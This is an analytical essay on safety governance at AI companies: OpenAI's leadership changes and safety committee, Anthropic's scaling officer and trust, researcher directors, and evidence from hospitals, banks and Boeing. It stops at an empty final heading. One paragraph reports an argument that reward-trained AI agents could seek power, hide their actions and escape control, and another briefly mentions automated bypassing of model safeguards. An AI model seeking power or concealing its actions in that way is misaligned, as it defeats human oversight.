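OpenAI changed its safety leadership repeatedly in 2026. In February it closed its Mission Alignment team and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Gizmodo reported that he resigned in July, a few days before news of Heidecke's exit. Agarwal left the same month. In August the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, in Tom's Guide, says she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist.

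The largest change came in July, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, placed the safety teams under Glaese. He told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told WIRED that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". This is a serious argument, because by the time of final tests the company has already made most of the choices that determine how the model behaves, and a safety team that arrives then can do little except ask for a delay.

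The merger gives safety staff more influence over how OpenAI builds a model, but it may also give them less power to stop it, because one executive is now in charge of both safety and research progress, which can conflict. If Jain thinks a model needs another month of work, she has to persuade Glaese, who is also responsible for research progress. Glaese has led alignment herself and may well agree, but an independent head of safety could take a disagreement to the chief executive without going through research.

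Scandinaro's mandate shrank within about six months. In February, Altman said the two of them would work "very closely" on changes across the entire company. By August, according to press reports, Scandinaro was concentrating on self-improving AI, while other staff handled biology and cybersecurity. Infobae reported that the Financial Times connected the change to an effort to cut secondary projects and focus on the main business. TNW later noted that the dispute was over whether the preparedness team still existed, not over the division of work, and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The narrower job may be just as important, since many researchers consider self-improving AI the most dangerous of the three areas. But Scandinaro, whom Altman hired to prepare the whole company for severe risks, no longer seems to have that job.

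There is some evidence that safety staff kept real influence after the merger. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns, which is roughly what Chen said the new structure would achieve. But the company had just been through the Hugging Face incident, and it might have been equally cautious under the old structure. A better test will be a delay that costs OpenAI a lot of money when there has been no recent scandal.

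### Whether more authority keeps people

Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer much more formal power than OpenAI gives its head of preparedness. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts, and monitors whether the policy has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They send their decision, the risk report, and colleagues' criticisms of the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors. At OpenAI, safety staff advise, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

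The Anthropic officer's approval is not enough if the company justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other companies' models already create similar dangers. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves, so someone has to explain to them the risks of both Anthropic's model and competing models. If an employee accuses the officer of breaking the policy, at least one director must receive the complaint.

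The office has also been stable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy, from September 2023, required such an officer, and Anthropic has kept the role through at least seven revisions. The role has had two known holders in just over three years and no known vacancy. OpenAI's preparedness post had three main holders and a 10-month gap in less time.

This looks like good evidence that authority keeps people in post, but there are other explanations. Both of Anthropic's officers were co-founders, who probably own a lot of the company and have strong reasons to stay. They already had influence over colleagues, so the title may have added little. Both also combined the role with another executive job, so neither had to give up a technical career for it. It is also unclear from the written powers how often an officer has used them to stop something.

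Anthropic's arrangement may work mainly because it gives responsibility for safety to someone who is already powerful. OpenAI did something similar with Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, and he left within a year. His exit is a poor test of the idea because it followed the fight over Altman's removal, but it does show that a founder can lose his standing when he falls out with the chief executive.

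The histories of these posts suggest that authority and trust are part of the problem at OpenAI. The company filled its preparedness post within weeks of advertising it, then narrowed the job within six months. Leike left in open disagreement over priorities. There may also be a shortage of candidates, because only one person in the table had clearly acquired board experience outside the company that appointed him. The evidence comes overwhelmingly from one employer, which journalists watch more closely than any other.

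### The people who said no

The public record mostly covers people who accepted a post. If someone turned one down because it had too little authority, that would be strong evidence that limited authority deters candidates, but usually neither the candidate nor the company has a reason to mention the refusal. Hazelbaker's first refusal became known only after she changed her mind.

This makes it hard for outsiders to tell the explanations apart. Suppose a company offers a safety post to five people with both skills. Four refuse because they would have no power to delay a release, and the fifth accepts. Or suppose only one suitable person exists and accepts at once. In both cases the public sees only the announcement of one new executive. But the company could get more candidates by changing the job in the first case, while in the second it would have to wait for more people to acquire the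 skills.

Companies could answer the question with records they probably already have of how many people they approached, how many had both skills, and how many refused and why. Recruiting firms may have this information too. Even a count without names would be more informative than a resignation letter, because people who leave can only explain why they left a job they were once willing to take.

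## Alignment researchers on company boards

Companies announce new directors and usually explain why they chose them, so board appointments leave a better public record than executive searches. Between November 2023 and October 2026, at least 19 outsiders joined a board at OpenAI or Anthropic, or the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Only two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, were machine-learning researchers, and both joined OpenAI's nonprofit board.

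### The board that dismissed Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Sutskever was the only leading machine-learning researcher on the board.

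On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four who voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair.

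A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. Distrust and safety concerns are hard to separate in Toner's account. She said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A director who can judge alignment research has little advantage over a lawyer if the company doesn't share the results with them.

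The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but not enough support from staff and investors to make the decision last. Sutskever's standing as a researcher didn't change that. His departure from the board left it without a machine-learning researcher for almost nine months.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, within two weeks of Jan Leike's resignation. The company appointed four directors to lead it: Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. None had a record in alignment research.

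The committee had technical knowledge because its members also included five employees, among them the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science. But they worked for Altman, who was also on the committee, and its first task was to evaluate safety processes that some of them ran. An employee in that position can explain the evidence well but still find it awkward to recommend against the chief executive.

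Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI (2024) credited him with the first methods for building deep-learning models with guaranteed robustness, meaning that small changes to an input provably can't alter the result. In 2023 his team found an automatic way to bypass language models' safeguards. That experience should make him good at questioning reports on whether safeguards work.

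OpenAI's announcement mentions no earlier directorship for Kolter, but it lists company jobs, including chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. If this was his first board seat, OpenAI found someone who could do both alignment research and board work by appointing a researcher without board experience, which is easier than finding one who already has it.

In September 2024 the company removed its executives and staff from the committee and made Kolter chair. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) lists the other members as D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. OpenAI (2024) had recruited Nakasone for his cybersecurity knowledge, since he had led both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. The new committee therefore divided the work among a researcher, a security chief, a lawyer and a technology executive.

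### The committee's powers

At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 it gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns, and it became responsible for approving the company's safety framework.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The memorandum requires the for-profit corporation to give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally prevent one. On safety questions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

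The committee's chair may not be a director of the for-profit corporation, but can attend all its board and committee meetings. The chair also receives all the information the board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about safety.

The memorandum is less clear about what happens before a release. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so its approval right should also cover training and testing, but the memorandum explicitly mentions halting only releases. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of models that OpenAI had not released. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the break-in.

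Under the memorandum, the for-profit corporation must also provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, as the same critics suspect, the nonprofit's directors can apparently require the corporation to provide some. But they may be reluctant to do so, because nearly all of them also sit on the for-profit board.

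### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano is the closest known case to the full profile. He joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and served as a trustee at Anthropic. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute*, 2024). He is now a senior technical adviser at its successor, CAISI.

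Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that the official had joined both of OpenAI's boards. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, describes him as a non-voting observer on the for-profit board. He can hear the for-profit's directors discuss a launch, but can vote on it only as a member of the nonprofit's board.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

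Christiano's argument begins with AI systems taking over AI research, which he thinks could happen in anything from several months to several years. Each improved system would then be better at building the next, and six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical. Very fast progress would leave less time to fix the problem and make the consequences of failure worse.

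Christiano doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he hopes to bring expertise to the committee. He wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

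### How conflicts of interest use up candidates

Christiano's career also shows why a few qualified people can't fill many posts. He left Anthropic's trust in April 2024 to work for the government. When he joined OpenAI's board, he kept his government job but agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters there and out of all model evaluations, whichever company made the model. The OpenAI Foundation cited his government work evaluating frontier models as a reason for appointing him. Those evaluations had been a large part of his job, and CAISI lost his help with them.

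Anthropic's trust had already lost Jason Matheny this way. He runs the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments, and left the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanation of both departures. Matheny and Christiano were the two trustees who knew most about AI risk, and both left within about seven months of Anthropic announcing the trust.

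Competition between the companies makes the shortage worse. Experienced directors often sit on several boards, but US antitrust law generally bars one person from being a director of two competing corporations. If five competing AI companies each wanted two researchers as independent directors, they would need ten people under this rule. Four would be enough if each could serve on three of the boards.

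Some of this scarcity comes from how strictly people apply conflict-of-interest rules. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both OpenAI boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. OpenAI evidently thought it could manage that conflict, whereas Matheny resigned over conflicts that were only potential. The cases aren't quite alike, because Anthropic designed its trust to be financially disinterested and government advisers must follow ethics rules. Still, a narrower recusal might have let CAISI keep Christiano's help on models from companies other than OpenAI. Those companies might have objected, though, to showing their unreleased work to a rival's director.

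### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors and advises the company's leaders. Its trustees own no Anthropic shares. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search for people with, among other qualities, a deep understanding of AI's risks. They were Christiano, Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah, the chair. Bahl and Shah ran global health and development charities, and Robinson ran an effective altruism organisation.

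The existing trustees choose new ones, in consultation with the company. None of the four they have added since Christiano left is a machine-learning researcher:

- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank and has worked at the State Department and the National Security Council. Anthropic connected his appointment to AI's growing effect on national security.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026. Anthropic emphasised his background in law, governance and international affairs.
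- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. Anthropic expects him to contribute to its economic research, among other things.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

Stubbs comes closest to being a researcher who could question an evaluation. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reports that he has written about AI models giving different answers to the same question, which makes research that relies on them hard to reproduce. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, so he probably has experience explaining technical evidence to officials. Other physicists have moved into AI, including Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, whom Observer's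 *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes as a theoretical physicist.

Stubbs filled one of two vacancies. Cuéllar had also left by then, so the trustees were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs. Before Stubbs joined, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston wrote that the trust represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but alignment and loss of control less well, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity.

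Anthropic's board has six publicly known directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is the only machine-learning researcher among them. He was vice-president of research at OpenAI and helped develop the use of human feedback in training, so he too has both skills. But a board exists partly to oversee the chief executive, and he can't oversee himself. The other directors are his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; Yasmin Razavi, an investor; Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

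Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, names Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan has relevant experience. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has presumably had to judge many times whether the evidence for a product's safety was good enough, though for medicines rather than AI models.

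At Anthropic, the people who know the most about alignment are founders and executives, and the people who oversee them come from other fields. OpenAI, by contrast, now has two researchers on the committee that reviews its executives' decisions.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no independent board. Its founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure with more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's directors oversee the whole group, from advertising to self-driving cars, so a model release is a small part of their work.

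Most of the oversight that would interest an alignment researcher happens in internal councils. In 2024 and 2025, the company described a Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. Legg co-founded the company and has written about the dangers of superintelligent machines since before it existed.

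Legg has the research experience and has worked with DeepMind's senior management since the company was founded in 2010. But he is an employee, like the five employees on OpenAI's first safety committee. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to publish full lists of its councils' members, so outsiders can't tell how many are researchers.

### How many members were researchers

The table counts members with a substantial record of machine-learning research. Whether a record is substantial is a judgement. Brockman, for example, has co-written papers but is better known as an engineer.

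| Body | Members | Machine-learning researchers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI nonprofit board, early November 2023 | 6 | 1 (Sutskever) |
| OpenAI safety committee, directors only, May 2024 | 4 | 0 |
| OpenAI safety committee, September 2024 | 4 | 1 (Kolter) |
| OpenAI safety committee, September 2026 | 5, if nobody has left | 2 (Kolter, Christiano) |
| OpenAI nonprofit board, September 2026 | 11 | 2 (Kolter, Christiano) |
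| OpenAI for-profit board, voting members, September 2026 | 9 | 0 |
| Anthropic trust, 2023 | 5 | 1 (Christiano) |
| Anthropic trust, October 2026 | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic board, late 2026 | 6 known | 1 (Dario Amodei) |
| Anthropic safety and risk committee, late 2026 | 2 | 0 |

Only four different people appear in the last column. Sutskever and Amodei co-founded the companies they oversaw, and Christiano used to work at OpenAI. Kolter is the only one who joined the board of a company that had never employed him. He knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

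OpenAI's for-profit board has no researcher with a vote, partly because a rule keeps the safety committee's chair, Kolter, off that board. The rule protects his independence, but it also means that the directors who approve the company's budget and strategy can hear a researcher's advice without needing a researcher's vote.

### Whether a seat brings real power

Some critics think a researcher on the board mainly lends the company credibility. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode told O'Brien that OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper". Calvin considered Kolter a good choice, but wanted his committee to be able to hire staff.

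Some evidence now suggests that the committee has real power. Kolter had declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever held up a release, but in May 2026 he testified that it had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. OpenAI may respect the committee, or the delays may have been short and caused little disruption. Nobody has published how long they lasted or what the committee was worried about. The 2023 dispute also suggests that a board's formal power can fail when the stakes are high.

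Anthropic's trust has less control over the company than its right to choose "a majority" of directors suggests. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the nominee needs approval from a board committee that the founders are likely to control. If they do control it, the trust can fill only three seats without their consent.

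Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to work through the directors it elects. Anthropic's original design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" and concludes that the founders and employees together can still overrule it.

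An alignment researcher who wanted to influence releases would therefore have good reason to prefer OpenAI's committee to Anthropic's trust, even if they had more confidence in Anthropic. Few senior alignment researchers can also work with company boards, and appointing one to a weak body takes up their time for little benefit.

### Whether companies capture their critics

Another objection is that a company can quieten its critics by appointing them. Directors owe the organisation loyalty, must keep its secrets, and come to know and like the people they oversee. Several alignment researchers objected to Christiano's appointment on these grounds, and one argued that association with OpenAI had made safety researchers less candid in the past. Christiano has acknowledged that when he left OpenAI in 2021, he signed its standard departure agreement, which restricted criticism of the company.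 He says he owns no OpenAI shares.

Christiano's public statement is evidence against capture so far, because few new directors announce that their industry, including their own company, isn't on track to prevent a catastrophe. But a statement written on joining is weak evidence of how a director will vote two years later. Christiano may also have softened it because he was becoming a director, and readers can't tell whether he did.

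A captured director and one who argues effectively in private look much the same from outside. Neither criticises the company in public, and in both cases the company may go on releasing models. This is a good reason to judge companies by what outsiders can verify, which is Christiano's own standard. OpenAI could help by publishing when and why its committee asked for a delay, once enough time has passed to protect confidential details.

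Even a director who keeps their independence speaks less freely. If a field has only a few people whom both researchers and officials trust, each one who joins a board leaves fewer to explain publicly what the companies are doing. The appointment might still be worthwhile, since one vote on a dangerous release could matter more than years of essays. But estimates of how many candidates are "available" leave out this loss.

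### Relying on one person

Toner has argued that AI safety should not depend on trusting any one person. Her experience in 2023 most clearly shows the risk of trusting a chief executive who controls what directors learn, but her argument also applies to expert directors. From September 2024 to September 2026, Kolter was the only machine-learning researcher on OpenAI's safety committee. If he had resigned, fallen ill or been wrong about a safeguard, none of the other members could have checked the research as well as he could.

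The alignment researcher Paul Christiano resigned from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in April 2024, and more than two and a half years later no machine-learning researcher has replaced him.

A board still needs researchers, because somebody on it has to recognise when a reassuring result is weak. Toner's argument supports appointing at least two, giving them staff, and letting them hear from outside evaluators without going through management. With that support, each would need fewer of the skills personally, whereas a sole expert has to be good at everything, which makes the post harder to fill.

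### What the appointments reveal about supply

In 2023 and 2026, two rival companies looking for someone with a deep understanding of AI risk both chose Christiano. If each had picked at random from the same 30 suitable people, the chance of choosing the same person would have been about 3%, compared with 20% if there had been only five. The coincidence is therefore evidence that few people were suitable, but it is weak evidence because companies don't pick at random. Christiano was unusually well known and had worked with several of Anthropic's founders at OpenAI.

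The small number of researchers among the 19 appointees is even weaker evidence of a shortage. Boards need people who understand accounts, law, security and government, and might want only one or two researchers even if many were available. Anthropic's trust chose Hastings for his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to AI's social challenges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025). That description gives no sign that the trust had looked for an alignment researcher and failed to find one.

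Announcements are an imperfect guide to what a board was looking for, because companies write them after choosing a director and praise whatever that person is good at. Still, OpenAI found Kolter about ten weeks after it formed a safety committee with no researcher among its directors. It had probably started looking earlier, but there is no sign of a long, failed search.

Anthropic's trust is better evidence of a real shortage. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company's revised prospectus still lists AI safety among the fields in which trustees should have expertise, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust had two vacancies and filled one with Stubbs, an astrophysicist. Perhaps the alignment researchers it approached worked for a rival, owned shares that posed a conflict of interest, or said no. Or perhaps the trustees thought Anthropic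 already had plenty of alignment researchers and wanted people with other expertise. The trust could help outsiders judge which explanation is right by saying whether it wants an alignment researcher for the remaining seat.

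## What studies of banks, hospitals and aviation show about expert leaders

When David Robinson left OpenAI, he urged AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other industries. Those industries have had longer to find out whether an expert needs to be in charge. Nobody seems to have studied leaders who combine technical research with board experience. But researchers have compared hospitals run by physicians with those run by managers, banks with strong and weak risk officers, and boards with more and fewer directors who know the business.

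### Physicians who run hospitals

Physicians ran only 235 of about 6,500 US hospitals in 2009. Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, wanted to know whether the best hospitals were different. For *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), she looked up the chief executives of the 100 top-ranked US hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. She counted anyone with a medical degree as a physician and measured quality by the US News and World Report score, which combines resources, death rates, patient safety and reputation among specialists.

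Physicians led 33 of the top 50 cancer hospitals but only 18 of the next 50. In the three specialties, physician-led hospitals scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point scale, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The number of beds did not explain the difference. But among cancer hospitals, having a physician in charge accounted for only about 9% of the variation in scores.

Goodall's theory of expert leadership is that people who have done an organisation's core work understand it intuitively and so make better decisions about it. They may also have more credibility with staff, which helps attract good people. She had already applied the idea to research universities. But she warned that nobody properly understood how expert leadership worked, and that her data could not show that physicians lead better. The best hospitals may prefer to hire physicians as leaders, or physicians may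 prefer to run the best hospitals.

Later tests have given mixed results. *Leadership Practices, Organization Structure, and Other Factors* covers 546 US institutions and uses the 2022–2023 edition of the same ranking. Having a physician as chief executive multiplied the odds of a higher rank by 1.59. Each additional physician on the executive board multiplied them by only 1.05, an effect that could easily be due to chance.

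The link disappears when researchers use other measures of quality. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2022) started with 6,162 hospitals, about 30% of which had taken part in the patient and safety surveys it used. Patients were more willing to recommend physician-led hospitals, but after adjusting for other differences, the study found no significant link with any measure. *Does the Chief Executive Officer (CEO)'s Educational Background Have an Impact* (Razick, Monroe and colleagues, 2024) compared safety grades at 172 academic hospitals. About a quarter of both the physician-led hospitals and the others got an A.

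One possible reason is that the US News ranking partly reflects specialists' opinions of a hospital, which a famous physician in charge could improve without making patients safer. If so, Goodall's result is better evidence about credibility with experts than about safety. Credibility still matters to an AI company, because researchers are probably more willing to bring bad news to a head of safety they respect.

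These studies also compare putting an expert in charge with having one work under a manager. A hospital run by a manager, for example, normally has a chief medical officer. The safety grades show no evidence that this arrangement harms patients.

### Risk officers at banks

The job of a bank's chief risk officer is much closer to that of a head of AI safety. Both have to tell colleagues that a profitable activity is too dangerous, and need the board's support if the chief executive disagrees.

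Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 72 large US banks for each year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the six components measured the risk officer's standing: whether the bank had one, whether they were an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two measured whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average.

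They then measured tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower. For a bank with average tail risk, that would mean a fall of 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. The larger estimate came from comparing each bank with itself over time.

The result is hard to interpret because a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for this with several statistical methods and concluded that changes in caution could not account for the whole effect. Their pay data were also weak. Banks publish pay only for their top five executives, so the researchers had to estimate the pay ratio in about four out of five cases.

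Who a bank's risk officer reports to may matter more than having one. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied the share returns of 372 US banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Having a risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. For 85 of the banks, they also knew who the risk officer reported to. After adjusting for other differences, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks where the risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the risk officer reported to the chief executive.

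These are very large effects, but only seven banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues also had no natural experiment to show that the reporting line caused the difference. Their results are still a useful warning about risk committees that seldom meet. Having a committee went with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting a year went with returns about 5 points higher. A committee therefore had to meet six or seven times a year for the second association to offset the first, and the average one met about four times.

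The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later made a better test possible. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one of the two methods gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it.

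The later study tested whether a bank had the post, not how powerful its holder was, so it doesn't refute the earlier ones. The researchers couldn't tell from public filings whether an officer had the required technical experience or actually reported to the risk committee. Their result applies mainly to banks near the size limits, but it suggests that a company gains little from creating a safety post if nothing else changes.

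Creating a new post for an expert may even do harm. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that risk officers encouraged US banks to buy the complex derivatives that hurt them in 2008. The study covered the 157 largest banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer held more of the riskiest derivatives, but not more of the traditional kinds, according to a summary by the University of Toronto.

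Pernell and colleagues suggest two reasons. Risk managers had lost influence in the 1990s and won it back by promising to maximise returns for a given level of risk, which made them favour derivatives. Other managers may also have policed themselves less once someone else was officially in charge of risk. Many Canadian banks also appointed risk officers but got into much less trouble, and Pernell says she can't yet explain why. The second reason would apply to an AI company whose product teams assume the safety team will catch their mistakes.

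### Directors who know finance

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and performed slightly better, then did much worse once it began. After 2008, reformers often blamed the crisis on directors who did not understand finance, which is nearly the opposite of what the study found.

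An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covers 193 to 322 financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. It counts bankers, professional investors, company treasurers and business professors as experts, which is a broad definition because few business professors could value a complex derivative. Even so, only 22% of independent directors qualified in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the institutions had no expert independent directors.

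In a study of 372 banks, Aebi and colleagues counted only directors who had been executives at a bank or insurer. A 10-percentage-point higher share of these directors was associated with a return nearly 4 percentage points lower during the crisis, but the relationship was not significant in every version of their analysis.

Minton and colleagues (2011) offer two explanations. The first is that directors have a duty to shareholders, who gain most if a risky bet succeeds and can lose no more than their investment if it fails, and that experts understand this better than laypeople. The second is that experts may be more comfortable with complex products because they know them well. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve their plans, but they couldn't rule out that banks already inclined to take risks had appointed more experts.

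A German study makes familiarity look more important. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, examined 200 regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. Cooperative banks have no stock-market investors hoping for a rising share price, so duty to shareholders is a less convincing explanation for this result. The researchers attributed it to overconfidence.

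An AI researcher on a board might be overconfident in the same way after working with powerful models for years without a disaster. The other explanation applies less to OpenAI, whose directors must not consider shareholders' interests when they decide safety questions. Expertise helps directors understand a risk, but whether they try to reduce it depends on what they want and whom they answer to.

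### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety when two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer, so having an expert in charge did not prevent the crashes.

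Boeing's board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. Its first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines. The other members were the chief executive of an electricity company and a former chief executive of an airline. All three came from fields where accidents can kill people, but none had made a career of designing aircraft.

Boeing also created a safety organisation that reported to both the committee and the chief engineer, and it had engineers across the company report to the chief engineer instead of to business managers. This gave people who found a problem a route to the directors that bypassed the managers responsible for sales. The arrangement resembles the one that worked best in Aebi and colleagues' small sample of banks.

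Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in 2021 a Delaware court let the main part of the case proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no regular process for discussing aircraft safety and had relied on management to raise it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The allegations never went to trial, but the case showed other boards that directors can face legal trouble if they wait for management to raise safety problems.

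The committee did not end Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The next month, a group of experts convened by the US aviation regulator reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of its staff on safety culture. Nobody can know how many accidents the committee has prevented, so the case is weak evidence on whether the committee helped. But it shows that directors can receive regular safety reports and still not learn what is happening in the factory.

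### Cybersecurity experts on boards

Companies have also complained of a shortage of directors who understand cybersecurity. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, proposed that they disclose whether any director had such expertise. The rule would not have forced them to appoint an expert, but investors would have noticed which boards had none. Some opponents told the SEC that there were not enough experts for all the companies, according to LexBlog's *Five Key Takeaways from the SEC's Final Cybersecurity Rules for Public Companies* (2023).

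The SEC (2023) left the requirement out of its final rules, which make companies report serious incidents and describe how they manage cyber risk. According to IR Magazine's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element*, the SEC became convinced that security depends mostly on management, and that directors with "broad-based skills in risk management and strategy" can often oversee it well without being specialists.

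The National Association of Corporate Directors welcomed the change. Inside Cybersecurity reported that the association thought management was the right level at which to ask about expertise, and that regulators should not influence who sits on a board. But SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw wanted the agency to keep considering whether companies should disclose their boards' cyber experts, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements for Public Issuers*.

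The SEC's decision is a useful precedent for dividing the job, but it isn't evidence that dividing it works. The SEC was responding to comments, and its stated reasons do not include a comparison of breaches at companies with and without an expert director. Many objectors also had an interest in the outcome, since current directors could have lost seats to security specialists. If experts were scarce, a disclosure rule might have encouraged more security chiefs to prepare for board work.

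### The case for dividing the job

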